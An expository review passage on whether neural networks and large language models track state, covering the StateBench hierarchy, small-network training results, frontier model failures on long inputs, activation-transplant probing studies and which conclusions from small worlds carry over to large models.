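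## Do large language models keep track of state on tasks of this kind?

The line, taxi and Othello experiments each trained a network on one small world. Large language models learn mostly from text, and researchers test them by describing a small world in a prompt and asking for its final state. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests small networks, open pretrained models and commercial frontier models on the same tasks. The frontier models did well on its two easier levels, but on the two harder ones they lost track of the state entirely in long inputs.

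### Four kinds of update

Each StateBench item gives some variables their starting values, lists a series of updates and asks for the final values. The levels differ in what an update can do:

| Level | What an update does | In a program |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | sets a value that never changes again | let x = 4 |
| aperiodic | overwrites a value with a new one | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| soluble | adds to the old value, wrapping round at a maximum | x = x + 5 |
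| general finite | copies or swaps values between variables | (x, y) = (y, x) |

The names come from algebra, and each level corresponds to the parts a task needs in its Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. A task is aperiodic if repeating any run of updates eventually stops making a difference. If $x$ is the combined effect of the run, there must be a number $n$ for which

$$x^n = x^{n+1}.$$

The clamped walk meets this condition because any run of moves amounts to a shift $d$ cut off at two limits, $a$ and $b$. If $d$ is positive, repeating the run moves the walker right until it reaches $b$, where it stays. If $d$ is negative, the walker moves left until it reaches $a$ and stays there. If $d$ is zero, the first repetition brings the walker within the limits and later ones leave it where it is. For example, on five positions, a walker that starts at 1 and repeats "right, right, left" ends the first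 repetition at 2, the second at 3, and the third and all later ones at 4.

The walk doesn't belong to the lowest level, that of r-trivial tasks, because a walker who has stepped from 1 to 2 can step back. In an r-trivial task, no later update can undo a change.

StateBench's aperiodic items are easier than the clamped walk. A model can get the final value of a variable just by finding the last assignment to it. This is like a clamped walk on two positions, but a walk on five also requires counting moves from the end it last reached. A good score on the aperiodic level therefore does not guarantee a good score on the line.

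Some ordinary code resembles the harder levels. The paper measures the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. The median is 8% on the two easier levels and about 75% on the two harder ones. Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, cluster at both extremes.

### Small networks trained on the task

The researchers trained networks of 275 million parameters directly on StateBench items with 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on items with up to 64,000 updates, to see what each of several designs can learn. They compared transformers, Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent design whose memory is a grid of numbers that it partly erases and rewrites at each token), and hybrids of the two.

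Gated DeltaNet was perfectly accurate on the first three levels up to 64,000 updates, and the hybrids were nearly perfect. The transformers learned the two easiest levels well at the training lengths. Beyond those lengths, transformers without position information lost accuracy immediately, while those with a common position encoding stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. On the general finite level, the transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet did, and its more flexible version stayed accurate up to about ten times that length.

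In theory, a transformer can solve every r-trivial task at any length, even when it computes with a fixed number of digits. The design therefore doesn't explain why the transformers failed on long r-trivial sequences, and training must have found a solution that doesn't work at every length.

The less flexible version of Gated DeltaNet, whose updates can't reverse the sign of anything in memory, also succeeded unexpectedly on the soluble level. Earlier theory had ruled out even a two-state counter for such a network, but it assumed exact arithmetic. The paper gives an update that turns the pair (0.12, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.16) and back if the network rounds each product to two decimal places. Without rounding, applying the update a second time would change nothing. The example shows that rounding makes a two-state counter possible, though the trained networks may have found a different solution.

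Walker and Lyons show how easily a test can miss failures of this kind. Their chess networks have only 3 to 43 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. At about 8 million parameters, the designs were easy to tell apart on held-out human games: the transformer got 74.4% of states exactly right and Gated DeltaNet 99.1%. At the largest size they all looked nearly perfect on human games, but not on games of random legal moves:

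| Largest networks | Human games | Random games cut to human lengths | Full random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE (recurrent) | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 (recurrent) | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The largest transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without a single mistake, compared with 76.6% of random games of the same lengths.

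About 17% of the positions in the human test followed a sequence of moves that also occurred in training. Every design still scored at least 99.9% when these positions were excluded, so memorised openings don't explain the high scores on human games. The networks may instead rely on the kinds of position that people tend to reach.

The last column also reflects game length. Full random games average 328 moves, counting both players, while the human games average 69. In the full random games, Gated DeltaNet got the whole board right 87% of the time but got the two move counters right only 66% of the time. A network can therefore score low on the exact state mainly because it has to count past the numbers common in its training data.

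### Open pretrained models

Models pretrained on text did much worse on StateBench than networks trained on the task. The largest pretrained models were Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid version that includes Gated DeltaNet layers. For each item, a model chose from five final states, one of them correct, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Nearly all the models did well on r-trivial items. On aperiodic items, the two 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and accuracy fell as the sequences got longer. On general finite items, every model was at chance at every length. A hybrid with one twenty-fifth as many parameters as the larger hybrid had learned such items when trained on them directly, so the larger hybrid's design doesn't explain its failure. Pretraining on text apparently hadn't taught it to carry out the updates.

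These figures also overstate typical performance, because they take each model's best result across six wordings of the task. The same updates appeared as program code, spreadsheet instructions, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured lights and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay. On r-trivial items, small models were almost perfect with the magic numbers and close to chance with the spreadsheet instructions.

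A test with only one wording can't show whether a model fails because it loses track of the state or because it misreads the task. Harang and colleagues give a similar warning about their chess test of GPT-4o. The warning also applies to the 2025 orbit test of language models, which used one kind of prompt.

### Frontier models

The frontier models in StateBench were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. Stronger models have come out since. These four had to write out the final state instead of choosing from a list. They did well on r-trivial and aperiodic items, but on soluble and general finite items their accuracy fell to chance when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. At very roughly 15 to 25 tokens per update, that is several hundred to a few thousand updates.

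The paper calls them reasoning models, meaning they can write out intermediate steps before answering, but it doesn't report how much reasoning they were allowed or whether they could run code. A model that can run code could solve any of these items with a short program. Without code, it could write down the values after each update, but thousands of updates would take tens of thousands of tokens, and the model might reach its token limit or stop early.

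Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) specify these conditions more fully in *LEAPS*. They tested slightly older models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on inputs of 512,000 tokens, with medium reasoning effort and a prompt telling them not to rely on code. One task is the game of following balls under cups. Another, about piles of coins, is close to the bounded line. A pile holds between 0 and 100 coins, each step adds or removes one, and no step adds a coin to a full pile. Each pile therefore follows a legal-move walk on 101 positions without "stay", except that two piles sometimes swap places.

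In an early version of the coin task, adding and removing were equally likely, and a model could score very well by repeating the starting numbers. Yen and colleagues fixed this by giving each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink. On the final version, frontier models often scored no better than if they had repeated the starting numbers, and sometimes scored worse. They also did badly on the cups and on a simulated market. Since the coin task includes swaps, the result doesn't show that the models would fail on a single bounded line.

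Open reasoning models improved on some tasks when their token budget rose from 8,000 to 16,000, but not when it rose further to 32,000. Many tried to work through every operation and ran out of tokens. In one cup game, a Qwen model had reached swap 817 when its budget ran out. The question was about only one of 100 tables, so about 99% of the swaps were irrelevant, and skipping them would have helped more than a larger budget.

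Reasoning doesn't help equally with every kind of state. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a list, with tools switched off. For each model, they estimated the list length beyond which its count was usually wrong. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 was right at almost every length up to 317, and then its accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of lengths. The wording mattered here too, as one frontier model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with section signs.

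They also compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting was zero. On a second task, following four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning helped 12 of the 13 models that could do both, and the median model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps.

Dai and Fan suggest that this is because a model can write down where each object is after a particular swap and then find its place in the list of swaps again. In a list of identical items, it can't match a note such as "30 so far" to the thirtieth item. An unnumbered list of moves on the line may cause some of the same trouble, because a long walk contains many similar stretches. Numbering the moves would be an easy test, since each note could then refer to a move by its number and the walk would stay the same.

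### How pretrained models work out the state

The test scores don't show whether a language model updates a state as it reads or works it out only when it needs an answer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* by fine-tuning models from two older families, Pythia and GPT-2, to give the order of three or five objects after every step in a sequence of 100 rearrangements. Some of the models had been pretrained on text, and others started from random weights.

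The models learned one of two methods. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements, then combines the results, much like combining moves in pairs on the clamped line. The second checks whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, then combines rearrangements to find the correct one. The odd-or-even check resembles the step-number shortcut on the line without "stay".

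To tell the methods apart, the researchers ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activity for the early part of one sequence with the activity from the other and checked whether the answer changed. The length they had to replace to change the answer grew roughly exponentially with depth. This would be expected if the model combined rearrangements in pairs, because each layer would double the number of rearrangements that a token covers. Linear probes gave matching results. The researchers found no sign of a model updating the order one rearrangement at a time.

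Most models were accurate on sequences up to about the length used in training, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Models that used the odd-or-even check tended to fail at shorter lengths, though they kept getting the check itself right on longer sequences. Pretraining affected which method the Pythia models used. Pretrained ones mostly used the first method, while those that started from random weights mostly used the second. GPT-2 models were split about evenly whether or not they were pretrained, and sometimes a different order of training data was enough to change the method.

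These experiments show what a pretrained model can learn when someone supplies the true states. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods to follow situations in ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines that case and finds that models collect the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up the state as they process the text. A transformer can always do the same on the line by going back and counting the moves again.

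Dai and Fan found evidence that some models store a state. They examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters while the models counted. A linear probe could read the count at every depth they tested. In a list of identical items, the count rises with the length of the text, so the probe might have read the length instead. When they mixed in other items, they could read the count and the length separately.

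Past the point where a model began to miscount, the probe's reading still rose with the true count in the early layers, but more slowly, and it fell in the last layer. Some information about the count was therefore still present but no longer led to the right answer.

They then tested whether the models used this information. They transplanted the internal activity for the last eight to twelve items of one list into the model's processing of another list with a different count, and let the model continue. One model continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases, another in 9 of 20 and a third in 7 of 18. Control transplants left the count unchanged, as expected.

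In one of these models, the same kind of transplant also affected answers on the task of following objects through swaps. Depending on the setting, 28% to 59% of answers matched the transplanted state, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. In every case, the model could still correctly report the swap on which the two histories differed, so the edit hadn't simply left it unable to read the text.

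This suggests that some models keep a running state near the end of the text and use it for an immediate answer. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that models collect everything at the last token, but the evidence from objects covers only one model, and the effect was partial. The model may combine a stored state with what it can still look up. When it could reason before answering, it reread the list of swaps and, despite the transplant, gave the answer that matched the text in 38 of 39 cases.

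## Which conclusions carry over from a small world to a large model?

The transformer that came last in the inductive bias test on the line shares its basic design with most large language models, and people draw different lessons from results like this. Vafa and colleagues see a warning about foundation models, the general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. They write that the promise of such models depends on sequence prediction uncovering something deeper. Their own networks predicted well without a strong bias towards the true states. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a newsletter article about their work, concludes that large language models in their current form are "insufficient" for scientific discovery. It also objects that the orbit transformer, with 109 million parameters, is hardly a foundation model, since the largest models have about 10,000 times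 as many.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say that a model that can't learn accurate dynamics in a small world such as a pendulum is unlikely to learn them in a more complex system, but that success on the pendulum doesn't mean a model will scale to harder settings.

Others blame the training data. Internò and colleagues traced the orbit transformer's failure on the force task to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues blamed the way the original data presented positions. If they are right, the same design could succeed with better data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which compares network designs on synthetic tasks, treats failure on such a task as a sign of slow learning, since more training might still produce the skill.

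Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, attribute the failure to the transformer architecture itself. If a model computes each new state from the previous one, the new state has to appear in a later layer, so the model runs out of layers after enough updates. The early layers that process the next words also can't use what later layers have computed. In one of their examples, a man packs his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a question about his footwear as if this were a river bank, then answered that he would very probably find a cash machine there. Mozer et al. acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often, but think the design still has the limitation.

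The line is a poor example of that limitation, because a transformer can compute the position directly from the moves. Two layers are enough, even for the clamped walk. The transformer that did badly in the inductive bias test had 12 layers.

### Five kinds of inference

These arguments combine several inferences from small models to large ones:

| Inference | Finding in a small world | Conclusion about large models |
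|---|---|---|
| Existence | Networks trained only on moves represent the position | Models trained only on text can represent states of the world |
| Impossibility | No transformer of a certain kind can track the clamped walk at every length | Large transformers will fail on long inputs |
| Ranking | The LSTM relies on the position more than the transformer does | Recurrent designs will make better language models |
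| Mechanism | Transformers find the position by averaging the moves | Language models follow changes in the same way |
| Measurement | A model that always answers "stay" passes the legality test | Similar tests of language models can mislead too |

StateBench shows that a small model's failure or success does not necessarily carry over to a large one. Small transformers without position information failed on its variable-overwriting tasks when sequences were slightly longer than those in training, but frontier models do well on these tasks. A small hybrid network learned the hardest tasks when researchers trained it on them, while a much larger one pretrained on text scored at chance.

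A model that fails at tracking a state can also still reason well about the problem and contribute to research. Claude Opus 5.5 fell to chance on long items at StateBench's two harder levels. Yet according to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the same model helped develop the numerical constructions in the paper's proofs, including the one that lets a network use rounding to track a two-state counter.

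### What is different about a large model

A network trained on the line sees only walks, so it is always learning about the position. A text corpus mixes many subjects, and keeping track of something helps predict only some passages. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a later part of the same series, shows how much this can matter. On a synthetic task that requires following a chain of facts, a small transformer with one added component quickly became almost perfect. Allen-Zhu then trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of web text and tested them on chains of two facts, such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. With three possible years, guessing gives 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%, and most of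 that lead disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts. A small model's success is therefore weaker evidence about a large model trained on mixed text, and so is its failure if narrow training data caused it.

Text can also describe a world outright. The listener by the pond has to infer the number of lily pads, but a prompt can simply say that there are five. This weakens negative results, though having read the rules isn't always enough. When Vafa and colleagues tested language models on orbits, they gave 10 force values for each orbit of 450 observations, without saying that the values were forces. For a given planet and star, Newton's law reduces to

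$$F=\frac{k}{r^2},$$

so a model that recognised the quantity could have found $k$ from one value and calculated all the others. Most of the answers were poor all the same.

Positive results are also weaker evidence when a model learns from descriptions of the world. Li and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on what counts as a world model that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography and social facts. A probe that finds such a map in a language model may only be finding what was already easy to read from the text.

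A large model may be trained on many tasks that depend on the same state. The next move on the line doesn't depend on which inner position the walker is on, but the value of a variable in a program can determine what the program prints, which branch it takes and which item it reads from a list. Training on code therefore rewards keeping the exact value more than training on walks does. This makes negative results from small worlds weaker evidence about large models, especially the finding that networks group positions by their legal moves. However, training on many tasks that depend on a state doesn't guarantee that a model can use the state in all of them. Park's network, for example, could use new cities only for questions about distance.

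A negative result from a small model may not hold for a larger one, unless it comes from a proof that covers every size. A positive result may not hold either, because a larger network has more room for special rules. Melanie Mitchell suggests in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that people form abstract models partly because their memory and processing speed are limited, and that machines might need similar constraints. If so, a small network could be forced to learn a compact solution that a large one doesn't need.

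Written reasoning weakens negative results about what a transformer can compute, because the model can take one step for each token it writes and its number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. Mozer and colleagues call relying on written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as which meaning of "bank" is intended, and they object to the time and memory it takes. Written reasoning also weakens positive results about internal representations, because a model that has written down the position has less need to represent it internally.

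Tools help even more, since a short program can simulate any finite automaton exactly. The parser and program in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* solved every test document, but only because each update had a fixed format. To use such a program on ordinary prose, a model would first have to work out what happened. A network's failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system with tools would get the wrong answer, though tools don't change what the network can do alone. A correct answer from a program is also no evidence that the network tracked the state itself.

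### Existence

One clear case is enough to show that learning to predict can produce a representation of a state. In an early example from text, Li and colleagues describe a 2017 network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units detected very accurately whether the reviewer was pleased, even though nobody had labelled the reviews for this.

Results from small networks don't tell us which states a particular large model represents. Allen-Zhu's web-trained models were trained on many biographies and could repeat a birth year stated in the prompt almost perfectly, but most couldn't combine two such facts. The success of small networks on longer chains would have been a poor predictor of how these models performed.

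The best test would embed a bounded walk in ordinary text. A lift in a five-storey building follows such a walk, so researchers could write stories in which it goes up, goes down or stays still, without naming the floor. They could mix these stories into a pretraining corpus at several frequencies and train models of several sizes. The claim that a state representation exists would carry over if a probe predicted the floor more accurately from the trained model's activations than from the words alone or from an untrained copy's activations, and if changing the represented floor changed what the model wrote next. The study that hid an eight-valued variable in natural-looking text covers part of this test.

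### Impossibility

A proof about transformers of every size applies to the largest ones only if they match its assumptions. Whether a transformer can solve the clamped walk depends on how many digits it computes with. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* brings together theory showing that the only tasks a transformer with ordinary attention and a fixed number of digits can solve at every length are r-trivial ones, which excludes the clamped walk. Extra digits inside the attention step let it solve more tasks, but not the clamped walk. If the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and attention averages only the best-matching tokens, a transformer can solve every soluble task, including the clamped walk. Even with a fixed number of digits, the order in which the computer adds and rounds numbers can affect which tasks the transformer can solve.

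These proofs also concern inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs are finite. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer can track any finite automaton if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Going from one move to 65,536 takes 16 doublings, and Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter transformers have 32 layers, or two per doubling. Depth alone may therefore not prevent such a model from tracking state over that many moves, although Mozer and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily find a solution that exists.

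*Learning to Read Events* notes that the complexity argument against transformers applies only to StateBench's hardest level. The frontier models also fell to chance at the next level down, so that failure must have another cause.

To test whether depth is the cause, researchers could train models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers, and ask them for the final state without written reasoning or tools. If a model uses a new layer for every update, doubling the layers should roughly double the number of updates it can handle. If it combines updates in pairs, one or two extra layers could be enough to double that number. If depth has little effect, something else is the cause. Researchers should then let the same models write down each state, which ought to remove a limit that comes from depth.

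### Ranking

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ranking of architectures on small tasks carries over to a large model. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet layers. In small tasks that resemble code, hybrids of this kind stayed almost perfect at 128 updates, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as updates were added. At full size, the hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens.

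The ranking from the small tasks held in larger models, but the feature that mattered most in those tasks, the recurrent layers' ability to reverse the sign of values in memory, made almost no difference on text. Without it, the small hybrid's accuracy at 128 updates fell to 36%. At 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, the hybrid scored 0.667 bits per byte without it and 0.669 with it, where lower is better. The hybrid's advantage also wasn't concentrated in code, where following variables should help most. After a second stage of training on selected data, the 7-billion-parameter hybrid led by 32.9 to 32.1 on code and by 43.1 to 36.6 on a harder version of MMLU.

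Merrill and colleagues suggest that language modelling consists of many small tasks, and that a design that can express more of them learns more from the same data. They acknowledge that the result for the restricted version may conflict with this explanation.

Allen-Zhu tested more rankings, using 64 large pretraining runs. Results on small synthetic tasks had suggested that transformers would benefit from Canon layers, which mix into each token some information from the three tokens before it. In the large runs, these layers helped in every matched comparison. The small-task results had also correctly suggested that a simple recurrent design with Canon layers would catch up with Gated DeltaNet. Most of these differences were too small to see in an earlier experiment with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size in academic research, so a larger and more realistic experiment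 can be less sensitive than a small one.

Each small task ranks designs on only one skill. Walks on a line never require a model to look up a particular earlier fact, a skill at which Allen-Zhu's recurrent models were weak. When 2,000 tokens of unrelated text surrounded five stated birth years, none of these models retrieved the right year more than 73.3% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter transformers did so more than 97% of the time. The LSTM's lead on the line is therefore weak evidence about which design makes the better language model.

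Small tasks can mislead when used to filter out model designs. *CogScale* (2026) offers 14 synthetic tasks as a check before expensive training and argues that scaling up a design that fails basic tasks is futile. But a filter based only on Cycle Navigation, the ring task that recurrent networks solved and transformers didn't, would have rejected the transformer. *CogScale* avoids this particular mistake by covering many skills and using the transformer as its baseline.

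A sound test of a ranking would train the competing designs on the same text at several sizes, tuning the settings separately for each. It would also remove the feature that supposedly explains the ranking, as Merrill and colleagues did, to see whether the advantage disappears in the large models too.

### Mechanism

Conclusions about mechanism need the most evidence, because a method found in one network may not appear in another of the same size. When Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 models to track rearrangements, changing the order of the training data was sometimes enough to change the method the model learned. Averaging all the moves works well for small grid walkers, but we can't infer from that how a language model keeps track of a lift in a story.

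Mitchell raises the possibility that the collections of local rules found in the Othello network also explain why large language models are brittle in unfamiliar situations. To test such a claim, researchers would have to run the same intervention on a small model and a large one. They could repeat Li, Guo and Andreas's transplants of internal activity with walks on the line. If both models combine moves in pairs, the stretch of activity that researchers must replace to change the answer should grow with depth in the same way. Researchers should test the large model without fine-tuning, which could teach it the method they are looking for.

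### Measurement

Conclusions about a test's weaknesses carry over most easily. If a model can pass a test on the line without knowing the position, passing doesn't prove that it knows the state, and this is still true for a larger model. Ordinary text also has many continuations that, like "stay" on the line, are valid in any state. For example, a story about a lift can continue with "the doors opened" on any floor.

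Finding out whether a test misleads about a particular large model requires a stricter test of the same model. Allen-Zhu made such a comparison. An 8-billion-parameter version of Gated DeltaNet averaged 67.9 on 13 standard benchmarks, and a transformer averaged 67.1. But with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, Gated DeltaNet retrieved a stated birth year 68.2% of the time, while the transformer did so 98.2% of the time. A popular retrieval test also missed Gated DeltaNet's weakness, because it hides an artificial sentence about a "magic number" that stands out from the surrounding text.

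Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether a concern from simple environments applies more widely. They compared agents' rewards with the accuracy of their internal predictions several steps ahead, and found that agents could earn high rewards with poor predictions. For one type of agent, they removed the parts trained to predict reward and choose actions, so that it had to plan with its predictions alone. When the agent had learned from images, its reward on the pendulum and cart tasks dropped sharply. For a single agent trained on 30 control tasks, reward and prediction accuracy were essentially uncorrelated across tasks (correlation −0.11).

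The equivalent experiment for language models would reuse the lift stories. Researchers would score many models on whether their continuations are possible and, separately, on whether they can name the floor. If the first score doesn't predict the second, the legality test is as misleading for language models as it is for walks on a line.
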